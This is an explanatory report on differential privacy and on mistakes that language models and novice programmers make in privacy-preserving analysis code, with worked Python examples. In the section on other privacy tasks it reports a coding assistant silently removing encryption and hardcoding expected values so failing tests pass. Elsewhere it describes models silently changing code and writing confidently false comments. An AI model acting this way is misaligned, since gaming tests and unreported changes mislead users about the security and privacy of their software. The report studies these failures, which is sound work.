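# Novices, language models and privacy-preserving analysis code: the errors they miss and whether checking can be taught

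## What must a private data analysis program get right?

Private data analysis is the practice of publishing statistics about a group of people without revealing facts about any one of them. A hospital might publish how many of its patients carry a gene, or a software company how often its product crashes. The program that computes the published figure from the raw records has to protect the people in them. Some programmers now ask a large language model, a text-trained AI system that produces prose and code on request, to write that program. Chu, Tian and colleagues (2025) report in *DPCheatSheet* that students in their university course on the subject now give the problem to the model from the start. The model's code can run and print a plausible number but still reveal facts about individuals in the data.

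Deleting names from a dataset does not protect the people in it. A zip code, date of birth and sex can be enough to identify someone. Dwork and Roth (2014) describe two cases in their standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. In one, someone identified the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymized" medical records against public voter rolls. In the other, someone identified Netflix subscribers by matching "anonymized" viewing histories against the Internet Movie Database.

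Publishing only totals also fails to protect privacy, because comparing totals can reveal one person's data. Suppose an attacker knows that Mr. X is in a medical database and asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Both totals cover many people, but subtracting the second from the first shows whether Mr. X has the trait. In their textbook for programmers, *Programming Differential Privacy*, Near and Abuah (2025) include both removing identifiers and aggregation among the long-used methods that fail under modern attacks.

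### The definition

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that a program's output distribution changes little when one person's data enters or leaves the dataset. A program M satisfies it, with privacy budget ε (epsilon), if for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Two datasets are neighbours when one is the other plus all of a single person's data. Pr is the probability over the program's random draws, with the data held fixed. The program has to be random because one that always gives the same answer for the same data could satisfy the inequality only by ignoring the data. S can be any event, such as "the published share is above 0.41". The factor e^ε limits how much more likely one person's presence can make that event and, because D and D′ can be swapped, how much less likely. The factor is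 about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but usually a less accurate answer.

A common relaxation adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side, which lets the guarantee fail with a tiny probability. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure". Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, suggest thinking of δ as around one in a hundred million and ε as about 0.1, though the guarantee is still meaningful with a larger ε.

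Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can use a published result to guess whether a particular person was in the data. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker's rate of correct hits is at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms. With a privacy budget of ε = 1 and a 5% false alarm rate, the attacker can detect at most about 14% of the people who were in the data. This limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, so voter rolls and film databases can't help the attacker exceed it.

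The guarantee does not cover a study's findings. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study may have harmed the smoker, but it would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's record, so nothing leaked under this definition.

### The privacy unit

The protection the inequality gives depends on which datasets count as neighbours. That choice sets the privacy unit, which is what the guarantee protects, either one person with all their records or a single record. The difference matters when the data are a log of events in which the same person can appear many times. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, treat the person as the standard unit and the single action as a compromise. They had a real case in Facebook's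 release of counts of what its users did with shared web links, where the guarantee covered one action, such as a click or a like. The parameter was small enough that 99% of users, who had taken few actions, got something close to protection as whole persons, while the busiest 1% got less.

If a program protects single records at ε, removing one record can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^ε. Removing a person with five records can therefore multiply it by up to e^(5ε), so the guarantee is five times weaker for that person. The code may not show which unit, such as a record or a person, the programmer meant to protect. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit*, a chapter from a practitioners' handbook, makes the analyst responsible for identifying that unit before any other step.

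### Sensitivity, clipping and noise

To hide one person, a program must know how much one person can matter. The sensitivity of a computation f is the most its result can change when one privacy unit enters or leaves:

Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|, over all neighbouring D and D′

The maximum is taken over every pair of datasets that could exist, not just the dataset the analyst has. When the unit is a customer, a count of customers has sensitivity 1, but a count of visits has no finite sensitivity because one customer could in principle visit any number of times.

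Clipping deals with this by limiting what each person contributes. If the program keeps at most five visits per customer and drops the rest, the count of visits has sensitivity 5. But the analyst needs a good limit beforehand, and *Beyond Local Sensitivity via Down Sensitivity* points out, for the case of a maximum, that this limit may be what the analyst hoped to learn. Reading the limit off the raw data doesn't solve the problem, because the limit then depends on who is in the data.

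Once the program has the sensitivity Δ, it adds noise, usually with the Laplace mechanism, which releases f(D) plus a random draw from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε. This distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its density at x is exp(−|x|/b)/(2b), and its standard deviation is √2 times b.

This works because, for any output z, the density under D is proportional to exp(−|z − f(D)|/b), and under D′ to exp(−|z − f(D′)|/b). The two exponents differ by at most |f(D) − f(D′)|/b, which is at most Δ/b = ε, so the ratio of the densities is at most e^ε. By the same calculation, halving the noise scale b changes only one term in the formula, but the program then satisfies 2ε-differential privacy and nothing stronger. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions on differential privacy for language models, includes false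 claims made this way.

### Composition and post-processing

Real analyses release more than one number. Under sequential composition, if one release satisfies ε₁ and another on the same people satisfies ε₂, the two together satisfy ε₁ + ε₂. (For independent noise, this is because probabilities multiply, and e^ε₁ times e^ε₂ is e^(ε₁+ε₂).) Because the values add up, ε is called a "budget". An analyst with a total of 1 who wants ten statistics can allot 0.1 to each, but each then needs ten times the noise it would need with the whole budget. More refined accounting methods give tighter totals for long series of releases, but the simple sum is always a safe bound.

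Parallel composition is the exception that saves privacy budget. If each person falls into exactly one group, releasing a noisy count for every group uses only ε in total, because adding or removing a person changes one count. Lecture slides from OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, prove this for histograms. When the privacy unit is one row, each bar needs Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, however many bars there are. The condition is easy to misread, because categories that look separate can still share people. A restaurant can use parallel composition when it counts customers by age band, because each customer has one age, but not when it counts them by day of the week, because someone who eats there on Monday and Friday is in two of the counts.

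Post-processing does not weaken the privacy guarantee as long as it does not go back to the raw data. Once the program has released a noisy number, anybody can round it, plot it or divide it by another noisy number.

### A correct program

Chu and colleagues teach with a restaurant that wants to publish the share of visits lasting longer than 60 minutes. The privacy unit is one customer with all their visits, and the total budget is ε = 1. A correct program in Python can be this short:

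```python
epsilon = 1.0
max_visits = 5

# keep at most five visits per customer, chosen at random
visits = df.sample(frac=1).groupby("VisitorId").head(max_visits)

eps_each = epsilon / 2
scale = max_visits / eps_each        # 5 / 0.5 = 10

noisy_long  = (visits["Time spent"] > 60).sum() + np.random.laplace(0, scale)
noisy_total = len(visits) + np.random.laplace(0, scale)
share = noisy_long / noisy_total
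```

Suppose 10,000 visits remain after clipping and 4,000 of them are long, so the true share is 0.4. One customer can add at most five visits to either count, so each count has sensitivity 5. The total needs noise as well as the count of long visits, because adding a customer can change both. Both counts use the same people's data, so by sequential composition each gets half the privacy budget, or 0.5. The noise on each count therefore has scale 5/0.5 = 10 and a standard deviation of about 14. Dividing the noisy counts is post-processing, so it uses no more of the budget.

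The error in the share is approximately the noise in the first count minus 0.4 times the noise in the second, all divided by 10,000. Its standard deviation is 14.14 × √1.16 / 10,000, or about 0.0015. The restaurant therefore publishes something like 0.401 or 0.399, which is accurate enough for its readers. A customer with five long visits moves the true share from 0.4 to 0.4003, a fifth of the typical error, which is too little for anyone to detect. For a smaller restaurant with 100 visits, the same noise produces an error of around 0.15, which makes the published share close to useless.

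The 0.0015 does not include the error from clipping. If the regulars are also the people who linger over dessert, discarding their visits after the fifth lowers the share before the program adds any noise, and no increase in the privacy budget can correct this.

This program is correct, but it isn't the best one for the job. Dwork and Roth stress that a task usually has many differentially private algorithms, some more accurate than others. The restaurant could count long visits and short visits instead of long visits and all visits. A customer's five visits would then change the two counts by a total of five, so noise of scale 5 on each count would be enough to stay within the whole budget of 1. The error in the share would fall to about 0.0005, a third of what it was, with the same privacy guarantee. A reader could easily mistake this change for a matter of taste.

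(A stickler would object to the noise itself. Computers store decimals with limited precision, and Kifer and colleagues warn that many existing systems have known weaknesses on that account. A production system would draw its noise from a vetted library.)

### Why the errors are silent

If the programmer forgets that a customer can visit more than once and sets the sensitivity to 1, the noise on each count has scale 2 instead of 10. The program still runs and prints 0.4002. But a customer with five long visits shifts each count by 2.5 times the noise scale, so each release has a privacy loss of 2.5 and the two together have a privacy loss of 5. This makes the factor 148 instead of the 2.7 that the programmer expects.

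This is a silent error, a mistake that leaves the program running and its output plausible. Ordinary tests would miss it, because the program does not crash and the share lies between 0 and 1, close to the true value. The share is even closer than the correct program's answer because it contains less noise, so the broken version would score better on a test for accuracy.

A core insight of differential privacy, according to Damien Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, is that anonymization should be a property of the process and not of its output. Both programs could have printed 0.4002, but they differ in how likely they were to print it, or any other output, on this dataset and on its neighbours. One run gives almost no information about those probabilities.

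Running a program many times gives only limited evidence that it is private. Kifer and colleagues observe that the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible output, so passing a test means only that the test found no violation. Gilbert and McMillan describe a program that nearly always prints 0 but, with probability δ, prints something that identifies the whole database. If δ is one in a hundred million, a tester who runs the program a million times has about a 1% chance of seeing the leak. Gilbert and McMillan prove that no number of runs can verify pure differential privacy for a program whose inner workings are hidden. They also prove that verifying a guarantee takes at least as many runs as breaking a program that lacks it. This makes strong guarantees hard to verify, because under a strong guarantee it takes a great many runs to tell two neighbouring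 datasets apart.

Having the source code is better, but no algorithm can decide for arbitrary code whether it is differentially private. Some tools catch particular kinds of violation, but Kifer and colleagues hold that confidence in a program should rest on mathematical argument, with tests as a supplement. For a short script like the restaurant's, that means a person reads it and checks what the unit is, how much one unit can change each result, whether every path from the data to the output has noise added, and what the budgets add up to.

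Specialists also get this wrong. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries, several of them widely used, and found 13 privacy violations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) cites a manual review of the sparse vector technique, a standard method for answering many yes-or-no questions on a small privacy budget. The review found that most published versions of the technique were not differentially private at all.

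In this report, a novice is someone who may program well but has little or no training in the method that the code must implement. The six novices whom Chu and colleagues first observed were all students of data science or computer science. They counted as novices because they could not name any technique for achieving differential privacy and had never implemented one. Such a person can follow every line of the restaurant program without knowing why the 5 is there.

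The same problem arises wherever a program can be wrong without looking wrong, in statistics as much as in security. Differential privacy is an unusually clear example because its definition settles what counts as an error. Chu and colleagues could mark a program as invalid if it claimed a privacy budget of 1.0 but used 2.0, however reasonable its output. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy, and that a lack of standards makes claims about it hard to compare.

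## What mistakes do language models make in private analysis code?

Chu and colleagues checked 15 programs from GPT-4o against the definition of differential privacy, and none satisfied it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and far stronger models have since replaced it, so the count is out of date. The mistakes are still worth studying because specialists have made most of them too, in libraries that other people rely on.

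The researchers gave the model a log of software use in which each row recorded one event, with a user ID, a time, one of seven product types and an event type such as "open", "save" or "error". The first task was to compute the average number of product types that a user uses in a year. The second was to compute a z-score for each product's error rate, which is how many standard deviations that rate is above or below the mean of all seven. The third was a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), a test of whether the mean number of errors per user differs between products by more than chance would explain.

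The prompts were detailed, so vagueness can't explain the failures. Each prompt listed the columns and their possible values, made one user the privacy unit, defined neighbouring datasets as those that differ by one user, and set the total budget at ε = 1. The researchers ran each prompt five times, in separate chats with memory switched off. They excluded differential privacy libraries, reasoning that models struggle to write working code with them because few public codebases use them. GPT-4o therefore had to handle the sensitivity, noise and budget itself.

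Two of the researchers then read the failed programs line by line and sorted what they found into five types. The 15 programs contained 21 mistakes:

| Mistake | Average | Z-score | ANOVA | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Unprivatized data-dependent settings | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Partial privatization | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Excess noise | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Exceeded budget | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

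The type of mistake depended on the task. All five programs overspent the privacy budget on the z-scores, which need an error rate for each of seven products, but no program overspent it on the average, which is a single figure.

### The five mistakes

A program misuses sensitivity when it sets the figure too low and so adds too little noise. One of the programs that compute an average has the line `sensitivity = 1`, although a single user can shift the average by up to 7. A user in a log of thousands would shift it far less, but sensitivity has to cover every possible dataset, including one with no users, for which a program might report an average of 0. Adding one user who has tried all seven products then raises the average to 7. With noise of scale 1, the privacy loss can then reach 7 instead of the stated 1.

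Cebere and colleagues found the same mistake in JAM, an algorithm for generating synthetic data. JAM scores its options by the difference between two error terms. One person can shift each term by 2, in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 4. The original research code used 4, but it seems this was replaced by a smaller number when the code was moved to a new package.

Another average program contains this line:

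`sensitivity = 7 / len(clipped_counts)`

The program scales its noise using n, the number of users in the raw data, but n is itself private when neighbouring datasets differ by one user. The idea is reasonable, because one more user can move the average by only about 7/n, and noise for a shift of 7 seems excessive. At ε = 1, the noise has scale 7/n with n users and 7/(n+1) with one more. At a distance z from the average, the first density falls off as exp(−nz/7) and the second as exp(−(n+1)z/7). Their ratio grows roughly as exp(z/7), without limit, so the program does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε. In a large dataset the leak is slight, since outputs that far from the average almost never occur. Chu and colleagues call this mistake an unprivatized data-dependent hyperparameter, where a hyperparameter is a setting that the programmer would normally fix in advance.

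Opacus, a library for training machine learning models with differential privacy, also reads the dataset's size from the private data. According to Cebere and colleagues, a similar problem had been reported over two years earlier and was still there.

Partial privatization means that noise protects some of the paths from the data to the output and misses others. One of the average programs computes

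`private_average = private_sum / true_count`

where the sum has noise and the count has none. This looks like a different mistake from the last one, but it can amount to the same thing. If the noise on the sum has scale 7, dividing by n leaves an average with noise of scale 7/n, which is exactly what the earlier line produces. The five types describe where a mistake sits in the code, and one leak can go under two names.

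Excess noise is the odd one out, because it harms usefulness and leaves privacy intact. Here the program adds noise directly to the average:

`noisy_mean = true_mean + np.random.laplace(loc=0, scale=laplace_scale)`

With the correct sensitivity of 7 and the whole privacy budget, the noise has scale 7, on a figure between 1 and 7. The result would be private but too noisy to be useful. Adding noise to the sum and the count separately avoids this. If each gets half the budget, the sum needs noise of scale 14 and the count needs noise of scale 2. For 5,000 users with an average of 3, dividing the noisy sum by the noisy count gives a typical error of about 0.004. A program whose only fault is excess noise still satisfies the privacy definition, but both programs in which the researchers found excess noise also had a privacy mistake.

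The most common mistake was exceeding the privacy budget. One z-score program used ε = 1 for the error rate of each of seven products. The same person may use all seven, so the total is ε = 7, at which one person's presence can make an outcome about 1,100 times more likely. MOSTLY AI, a commercial synthetic data engine, has a smaller version of this bug. Cebere and colleagues report that it can run two noisy routines on the same column, each at the full budget, and count only one.

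When the researchers showed GPT-4o a list of these mistakes and asked it to check its own code, it fixed the five average programs and none of the other ten.

### The events-per-product program, line by line

Chu and colleagues also print two flawed programs from ChatGPT in full, with an answer key for each. The first is meant to publish the average number of events per user for each product, at ε = 1. In shortened form it runs as follows:

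```python
EPSILON = 1.0
per_user = (df.groupby(["User ID", "Product Type"])
              .size().reset_index(name="events"))
totals = per_user.groupby("Product Type")["events"].sum()
users  = per_user.groupby("Product Type")["User ID"].nunique()

sensitivity = 1
for product in totals.index:
    noisy_total = totals[product] + np.random.laplace(0, sensitivity / EPSILON)
    print(product, round(noisy_total / users[product], 2))
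```

The grouping at the top is harmless. It produces a table with one row for each user and product, and the program hasn't released any data yet. The next two lines add up the events and count the users for each product, which is also fine, except that the code hasn't limited how many events one user contributes.

The code then sets `sensitivity = 1`. In the original, a comment beside this line gives 1 as the most that one user can affect the count, which is false because a heavy user may log 200 events in one product. In *Observations on LLMs for privacy work*, Damien Desfontaines, who reviews privacy software for clients, describes other false comments that a model had written with full confidence and that the next coding agent to read the file took as fact.

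Suppose 5,000 people use product A and log 20,195 events in total, 200 of them from one person. The true average is 4.039. Adding noise of scale 1 to the total adds noise of scale 0.0002 to the average, so the program prints 4.04 practically every time. Without the heavy user, there are 19,995 events from 4,999 people, and the program prints 4.00. Anyone who knows the other users' figures can tell from the second decimal whether this person is in the data.

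Dividing by `users[product]` is partial privatization, because that count is exact. The program exceeds its budget in the loop, which makes seven passes over data from the same people and uses ε = 1 each time. These are the three errors in the answer key.

The loop has a fourth problem, which the key leaves out. It takes the list of products from `totals.index`, which includes only products that somebody used. If product F has a single user, the line for F appears in the output only because of that person. Cebere and colleagues treat this kind of dependence on the data as a privacy violation in two libraries. IBM's Diffprivlib takes the set of possible labels from the data when it trains a classifier, and dpmm takes the range of possible values from the data when the user has not supplied one. The fix is easy here because the dataset description gives the seven product types, so the program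 can list them itself.

The expert procedure in the study suggests how to repair the rest. It limits each user to five events and divides the budget among 14 queries, two for each product. Applied here, with the limit of five counted separately for each product, it gives this program:

```python
products = ["A", "B", "C", "D", "E", "F", "Others"]
max_events = 5
eps_each = 1.0 / 14

per_user = (df.groupby(["User ID", "Product Type"])
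              .size().clip(upper=max_events).reset_index(name="events"))
for product in products:
    rows = per_user[per_user["Product Type"] == product]
    noisy_total = rows["events"].sum() + np.random.laplace(0, max_events / eps_each)
    noisy_users = len(rows) + np.random.laplace(0, 1 / eps_each)
    print(product, round(noisy_total / noisy_users, 2))
```

One user now changes a product's total by at most 5 and its user count by at most 1. At ε = 1/14, the total needs noise of scale 5 × 14 = 70 and the count needs noise of scale 14. Clipping removes 195 of the heavy user's events, which leaves product A with 20,000 events from 5,000 users and an average of 4. The table shows how making the repairs one at a time affects that average, with the list of products fixed from the start.

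| Version | Noise scale, total | Noise scale, users | Typical error in the average | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 1 | none | 0.0003 | no finite value |
| Clipped to 5 events, noise to match | 5 | none | 0.0014 | no finite value |
| Noise on the user count too | 5 | 1 | 0.0018 | 14 |
| Budget split 14 ways | 70 | 14 | 0.025 | 1 |

(The typical error is the standard deviation of the noise in the average. For the last row it is √2 × √(70² + (4 × 14)²) / 5,000.)

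The finished program prints a value such as 3.98 or 4.03. Removing the heavy user, whose clipped contribution is five events, changes the underlying average by 0.0002, which is far too small to detect when the error is 0.025. Nearly all of the loss in accuracy comes from the last step. A programmer who judges the program only by its accuracy would stop at the third row, where the budget is 14 times too large.

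For a product with 100 users and 400 events, the same noise produces an error of about 1.3 on an average of 4, which makes the figure hardly worth publishing. Keeping at most five events per user across all products would help, because one person could then change the seven totals by at most 5 combined, and the program would not have to split the budget by product. With half the budget for the totals and half for the user counts, noise of scale 10 would be enough for each total and each count. However, this rule would discard more data from people who use many products, so the better choice depends on how many users work with several products.

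### The z-score program

The second program is harder to fault on a first reading. It splits the budget correctly, with ε = 1/7 for each of seven error rates, and it even tries to work out a separate sensitivity for every product:

`sensitivity_per_product = max_user_errors_per_product / total_events_per_product`

Both quantities on the right come directly from the raw data. Suppose a product has 20,000 events and the user with the most errors has logged 40. The sensitivity is then 40/20,000 = 0.002 and the noise scale is 0.014. If that user leaves and the next highest has logged 5 errors, the noise scale falls to about an eighth of that. The amount of noise therefore depends on whether one particular person is in the data.

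For example, if a product has no errors, the highest error count is 0, so the noise has scale 0 and the program always publishes a rate of exactly 0. If one user logs a single error, the published rate is above 0 at least half the time, and any positive rate proves that somebody had an error. Cebere and colleagues found a similar problem in Synthcity, a library for synthetic data, where a certain setting reduces the noise scale to zero and the code releases the true value.

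The other mistake in the answer key is excess noise, because the program adds noise to the rate instead of to the two counts behind it. A single user can move an error rate from 0 to 1 in a nearly empty dataset, so a private version of this design would need noise of scale 7 on a number between 0 and 1. The generated program adds less noise than that only because it understates the sensitivity, which leaves it without a privacy guarantee. It is still less accurate than the expert procedure, which adds noise of scale 70 to both the error count and the event count. For the product with 20,000 events, the typical error in the rate is 0.005 with the expert procedure and 0.02 with the generated program. The generated program is the noisier of the two whenever some user has logged more than about ten errors.

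The expert procedure also has a weakness in its final step, which checks whether the noise is too large. Chu and colleagues consider the noise acceptable if every product has at least five error events, because the count then matches the sensitivity. But with a fourteenth of the budget, the noise on a count of five would have scale 70.

The answer key for this program also seems incomplete. The sensitivity formula covers only users with many errors, but removing a user with many error-free events also changes the rate. Removing someone who logged 2,000 events without an error raises it from 800/20,000 (0.040) to 800/18,000 (0.044). This increase is more than twice the 0.002 that the program allows for, so the formula would be wrong even if calculating sensitivity from the data were harmless.

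The key's larger omission concerns the end of the program, which collects the results in a table with three columns. These hold the noisy error rates, the z-scores and, under the heading "True Error Rate", the exact rates without noise. The listing stops once it has built the table, so an analyst could still drop the third column before sharing anything. If the analyst shares the table unchanged, the exact rates are published and the noise no longer protects them. This is partial privatization by the study's definitions, but the key lists only the data-dependent settings and the excess noise.

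Raw figures can also leak through parts of a project that nobody thinks of as output. Desfontaines shows a session in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote notes in the source code to justify its choices. Some of the notes included accuracy figures that came directly from the raw data.

### Why a compiler does not help

Both of these programs run. Most large studies of errors in generated code leave such programs out or detect only some of their errors. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 code samples from seven models, in C, C++, Java and Rust, that failed to compile or failed while running. It excluded programs that ran and gave wrong answers. Wrong answers are harder to judge consistently on that scale because someone has to work out what the program was supposed to do, whereas a failed compilation comes with a message that identifies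 the problem.

The errors in their collection are mostly mundane. More than half of the compilation errors in C++ came from a missing import, the line that tells the compiler which standard tools the program uses. In Java and Rust, the largest group of errors, at 43%, were values of the wrong type. The newest and largest open model of the seven made far fewer such errors. It produced 102 compilation errors in C++, compared with 2,486 from one of the small models. Only one was a missing import, which was the most common error for each of the other six models.

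If `sensitivity = 1` is wrong, the code raises no error at any stage, whereas a forgotten import stops the program before it can release anything. As models get better at writing code that runs, users see fewer of the crashes that might have prompted a closer look, while privacy mistakes still produce no errors.

Coding agents can now run and test their own work, which Desfontaines finds very helpful for ordinary bugs and almost useless for privacy. He has reviewed differential privacy features that non-specialists built with language models. He was pleasantly surprised that the designs roughly made sense, but he calls the code "always flawed", with basic mistakes in some places and subtle ones in others. In one case, a model wrote correct code, then replaced it with incorrect code after Desfontaines asked a naive question. He presents all this as anecdotal. He also sells such reviews, and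 he notes that he hears only from people who sought one.

His account is close to the best available evidence on how newer models handle differential privacy code. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether recent models can judge claims about private algorithms, but they list detecting privacy violations in code as future work.

### Other privacy tasks

Few studies have tested generated code for other privacy tasks. There seems to be no published test of the scripts that models write for de-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details from records. Researchers have tested models that remove these details from text directly, but that is a different skill from writing a script to do it. Madampe, Grundy and Arachchilage (2025), in *AI-based Programming Assistants for Privacy-related Code Generation*, surveyed 51 professional developers, but a survey measures what developers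 think of the code, not whether it protects anyone.

*TFHE-Coder* (Kumar, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test in which models wrote short pieces of code for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. Off-the-shelf models showed significant limitations, but adding examples and reference material to the prompt reduced the errors. The measures included whether the code compiled and how closely it resembled a reference solution, and a program can do well on both and still be insecure.

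*Bad Vibes*, a trial by the campaign group Privacy International, has the clearest case of a silent error outside statistics. An experienced developer asked a coding assistant for a messaging app and found that the app sent every message unencrypted. When the developer asked for encryption, the assistant invented its own scheme, then switched to an outdated standard. When the developer objected again, it began removing the encryption without saying so. The app still sent and received messages as before. On the server for the same project, the assistant made failing tests pass by writing the expected values into the code. The trial covered one developer and a handful of projects, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

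The most systematic test, *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026), examined Android apps for data minimization, the principle that an app should collect and keep no more personal data than it needs. The researchers wrote 30 prompts describing what an app should do and counted the risky practices in the generated code. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 46, GPT-5.2 and the coding tool Cursor 57 each, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 59. Nearly half of these practices involved letting Android back up an app's data with too few limits on what it copied. Human developers make similar mistakes, and 46% of 9,875 existing apps in the study had backups switched on with no rules about what to include.

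None of the four made a mistake with fingerprints or faces. Android handles both itself and passes the app only a yes or no, so there is little for a model to get wrong. Desfontaines wants differential privacy libraries to work similarly, with the assumptions and guarantees built into interfaces that are hard to misuse.

When the researchers added their own coding guidelines to the prompts, the number of risky practices fell to zero for all four. They conclude that the models could write careful code but had not been told to. Because the guidelines and the count came from the same study, the result shows that models can follow a specific list, but it is weaker evidence about risks that the list leaves out. It also doesn't carry over easily to differential privacy, where Chu and colleagues stated the requirement in every prompt and GPT-4o, an older model, still failed. A model can follow most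 of the Android guidelines one line at a time, for example by requesting only the database columns it needs and keeping passwords out of the logs. But whether `sensitivity = 1` is right depends on what the program did to the data twenty lines earlier and on how many other results it will publish about the same people.

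## Can novices write a private analysis with a language model's help?

A wrong line such as `sensitivity = 1` does no harm if the person who asked for the program notices it and gets it fixed. To test whether novices do, Chu and colleagues gave one task to six novices and three experts and encouraged them all to use ChatGPT. All six novices handed in programs that broke the privacy settings they had stated themselves, while all three experts handed in correct ones, even when ChatGPT's first draft was invalid.

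Participants imagined that they worked for a software company and had to find out which of its seven product types had an error rate above the average. The data were the same kind of log that the researchers used to test GPT-4o. The results would go to collaborators, so they had to satisfy differential privacy, but the instructions gave no privacy budget and did not define the privacy unit. Everyone worked in their preferred Python setup, thought aloud and could ask the researchers questions. Sessions had no time limit and ended when the participant felt confident in the program or chose to stop. The researchers do not report how many novices stopped for each reason.

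The researchers then checked whether each program ran, computed the z-scores correctly and kept to the privacy unit and budget its author had declared. The privacy standard was lenient, because a novice who declared protection for single events at ε = 5 only had to deliver that level of protection.

Four of the novices were undergraduates and two were master's students. Four of the novices had heard of differential privacy, but only one knew that a small ε means strong protection. The experts were a professor and two PhD students, each with at least two years of research in the field. The recruitment notice described an AI-assisted programming task and did not mention differential privacy, but the sign-up survey asked what people knew about it.

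Nine people are enough to show a difference between experts and novices but too few to measure a failure rate. If expertise made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 84 chance that the three correct programs all came from the three experts. But even if 39% of all novices could do the task, a group of six would all fail about one time in twenty. The researchers were looking for kinds of difficulty, and they stopped recruiting when another round of participants showed them nothing new.

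### Stating the unit and the budget

One novice, N2, asked ChatGPT only to "propose a solution using differential privacy". With prompts like this, the assistant chose a privacy budget without being asked. It also mixed up privacy units, describing protection for whole users but calculating the sensitivity for single events. A user who logged many events then gets much weaker protection than the program's description states.

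The experts wrote first prompts that were no more precise, but unlike the novices, they recognized the mismatch when they saw the code. The professor, E3, told ChatGPT that its solution was fine for protecting events and then asked, "But can we get user-level DP?" A novice could have asked the same question, but only after noticing that the code protected events rather than users.

Participants who did think about the budget got little help from ChatGPT. It set ε to 1.0 without giving a reason and accepted any other value they proposed. This makes every value look equally good to someone who doesn't know what ε does.

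Chu and colleagues built a prototype with a form that required people to state both settings. Users entered the analysis, the unit and the budget, a GPT model wrote the program, and the prototype then displayed a checklist of common mistakes. The researchers tried it on four people, three of whom had little or no experience of implementing differential privacy. The form stopped the novices from leaving the settings to the model, but they didn't know enough to work through the checklist.

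### Reading the explanation

Novices relied on ChatGPT's explanations to understand the code. After reading about sensitivity, N1 asked whether it meant the largest change possible in theory or the largest change from adding or removing one unit in the dataset at hand. It means the theoretical maximum. N1 had found the point on which the z-score program in the last section fails, but did not know which answer to choose.

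Another participant did not understand what D1 and D2 in the definition referred to, because the task came with only one dataset. The second dataset is hypothetical, and a programmer used to testing code on the file they have has no reason to imagine another.

The length of the explanations was another problem. "ChatGPT explained too much beyond my task, and I felt tired halfway through," N3 said afterwards. Experts got equally long answers but could skip most of the text. When E1 remarked that the program needed clipping, ChatGPT produced an analysis of strategies and limits that E1 dismissed as too long. E1 then asked it to compare just two options, limiting each user's events separately for each product or limiting them across all products together. This choice affects accuracy more than any other in an analysis like this one, but a novice reading a long answer would see nothing to show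 that it matters more than the surrounding paragraphs.

### Noticing a fault

Novices noticed odd things, mostly in the output. N1 wanted to know why all the error rates were 0 or 1. N3 saw that a noisy z-score was close to the true one and wondered whether the noise could be protecting anyone.

Neither observation can show whether a program is private, though both were sensible things to ask about. Suppose a program adds noise directly to seven error rates with a total privacy budget of 1. With the correct sensitivity, the noise has scale 7, and if the program then trims its results to the range from 0 to 1, about 93% of them come out as exactly 0 or exactly 1. The output looks broken, but the program keeps its privacy guarantee. A good program publishes figures close to the true ones whenever there is plenty of data. A novice who judges by the output could therefore reject a private program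 because its results look wrong, or a good one because its results look too accurate.

The important faults were in the code, where the novices found fewer problems. Chu and colleagues recorded participants accepting `sensitivity = 1` where it did not apply, and copying generated code into a notebook without checking it. One participant worried that adding noise might not be enough and wanted the program to satisfy the formal inequality. That is the correct standard, but applying it requires working out the sensitivity and adding up the budgets, the same steps the novices were already stuck on.

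### Directing a repair

N1 had code that, like the expert procedure, added noise to the number of errors and the total number of events for each product. Two exchanges later, ChatGPT's code added the noise to the error rates instead, with no mention of the change. The researchers describe the change in this order, but in the remark they quote from N1, the noise moves from the rates to the counts. N1 was left unsure where to add the noise.

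The change matters because the two designs differ in the number of releases and the sensitivity of each. Adding noise to the rates means seven releases, each with a sensitivity of 1. Adding noise to the counts means fourteen releases, each with a sensitivity of 5 if the program keeps at most five events per user for each product. If the noise moves from the rates to the counts but the scale stays at 7, each release has a privacy loss of 5/7, and the fourteen together have a loss of up to 10 instead of 1. Someone who knows the method would recalculate both the number of releases and the sensitivity after moving the noise.

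The two groups also used the conversation differently. Novices often stopped to ask what a term meant, and the answers often brought in more new terms. When they returned to the code, it was sometimes inconsistent with what they had before. Experts asked few such questions and had ChatGPT fix one error at a time. The researchers also noted that after many instructions the model had trouble following them consistently. Asking for explanations may therefore have both tired the novices and made their code less consistent by lengthening the conversation.

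### What the assistant contributed

ChatGPT did help the novices a lot. Six people who could not name one technique for differential privacy each produced a program in a single session. N1 had a sound design for the noise at one point, and learned enough about sensitivity to ask a precise question about it. For the experts, ChatGPT wrote most of a correct program from a few prompts.

The study can't show how much ChatGPT helped, because every participant worked with it. Novices with only a textbook might have failed just as often, or given up before they had a program. They might also have done better, if reading more slowly had made them work out what sensitivity means before writing any code. The researchers do not name the ChatGPT model that participants used, and today's models are far stronger than any available when the study came out in September 2025.

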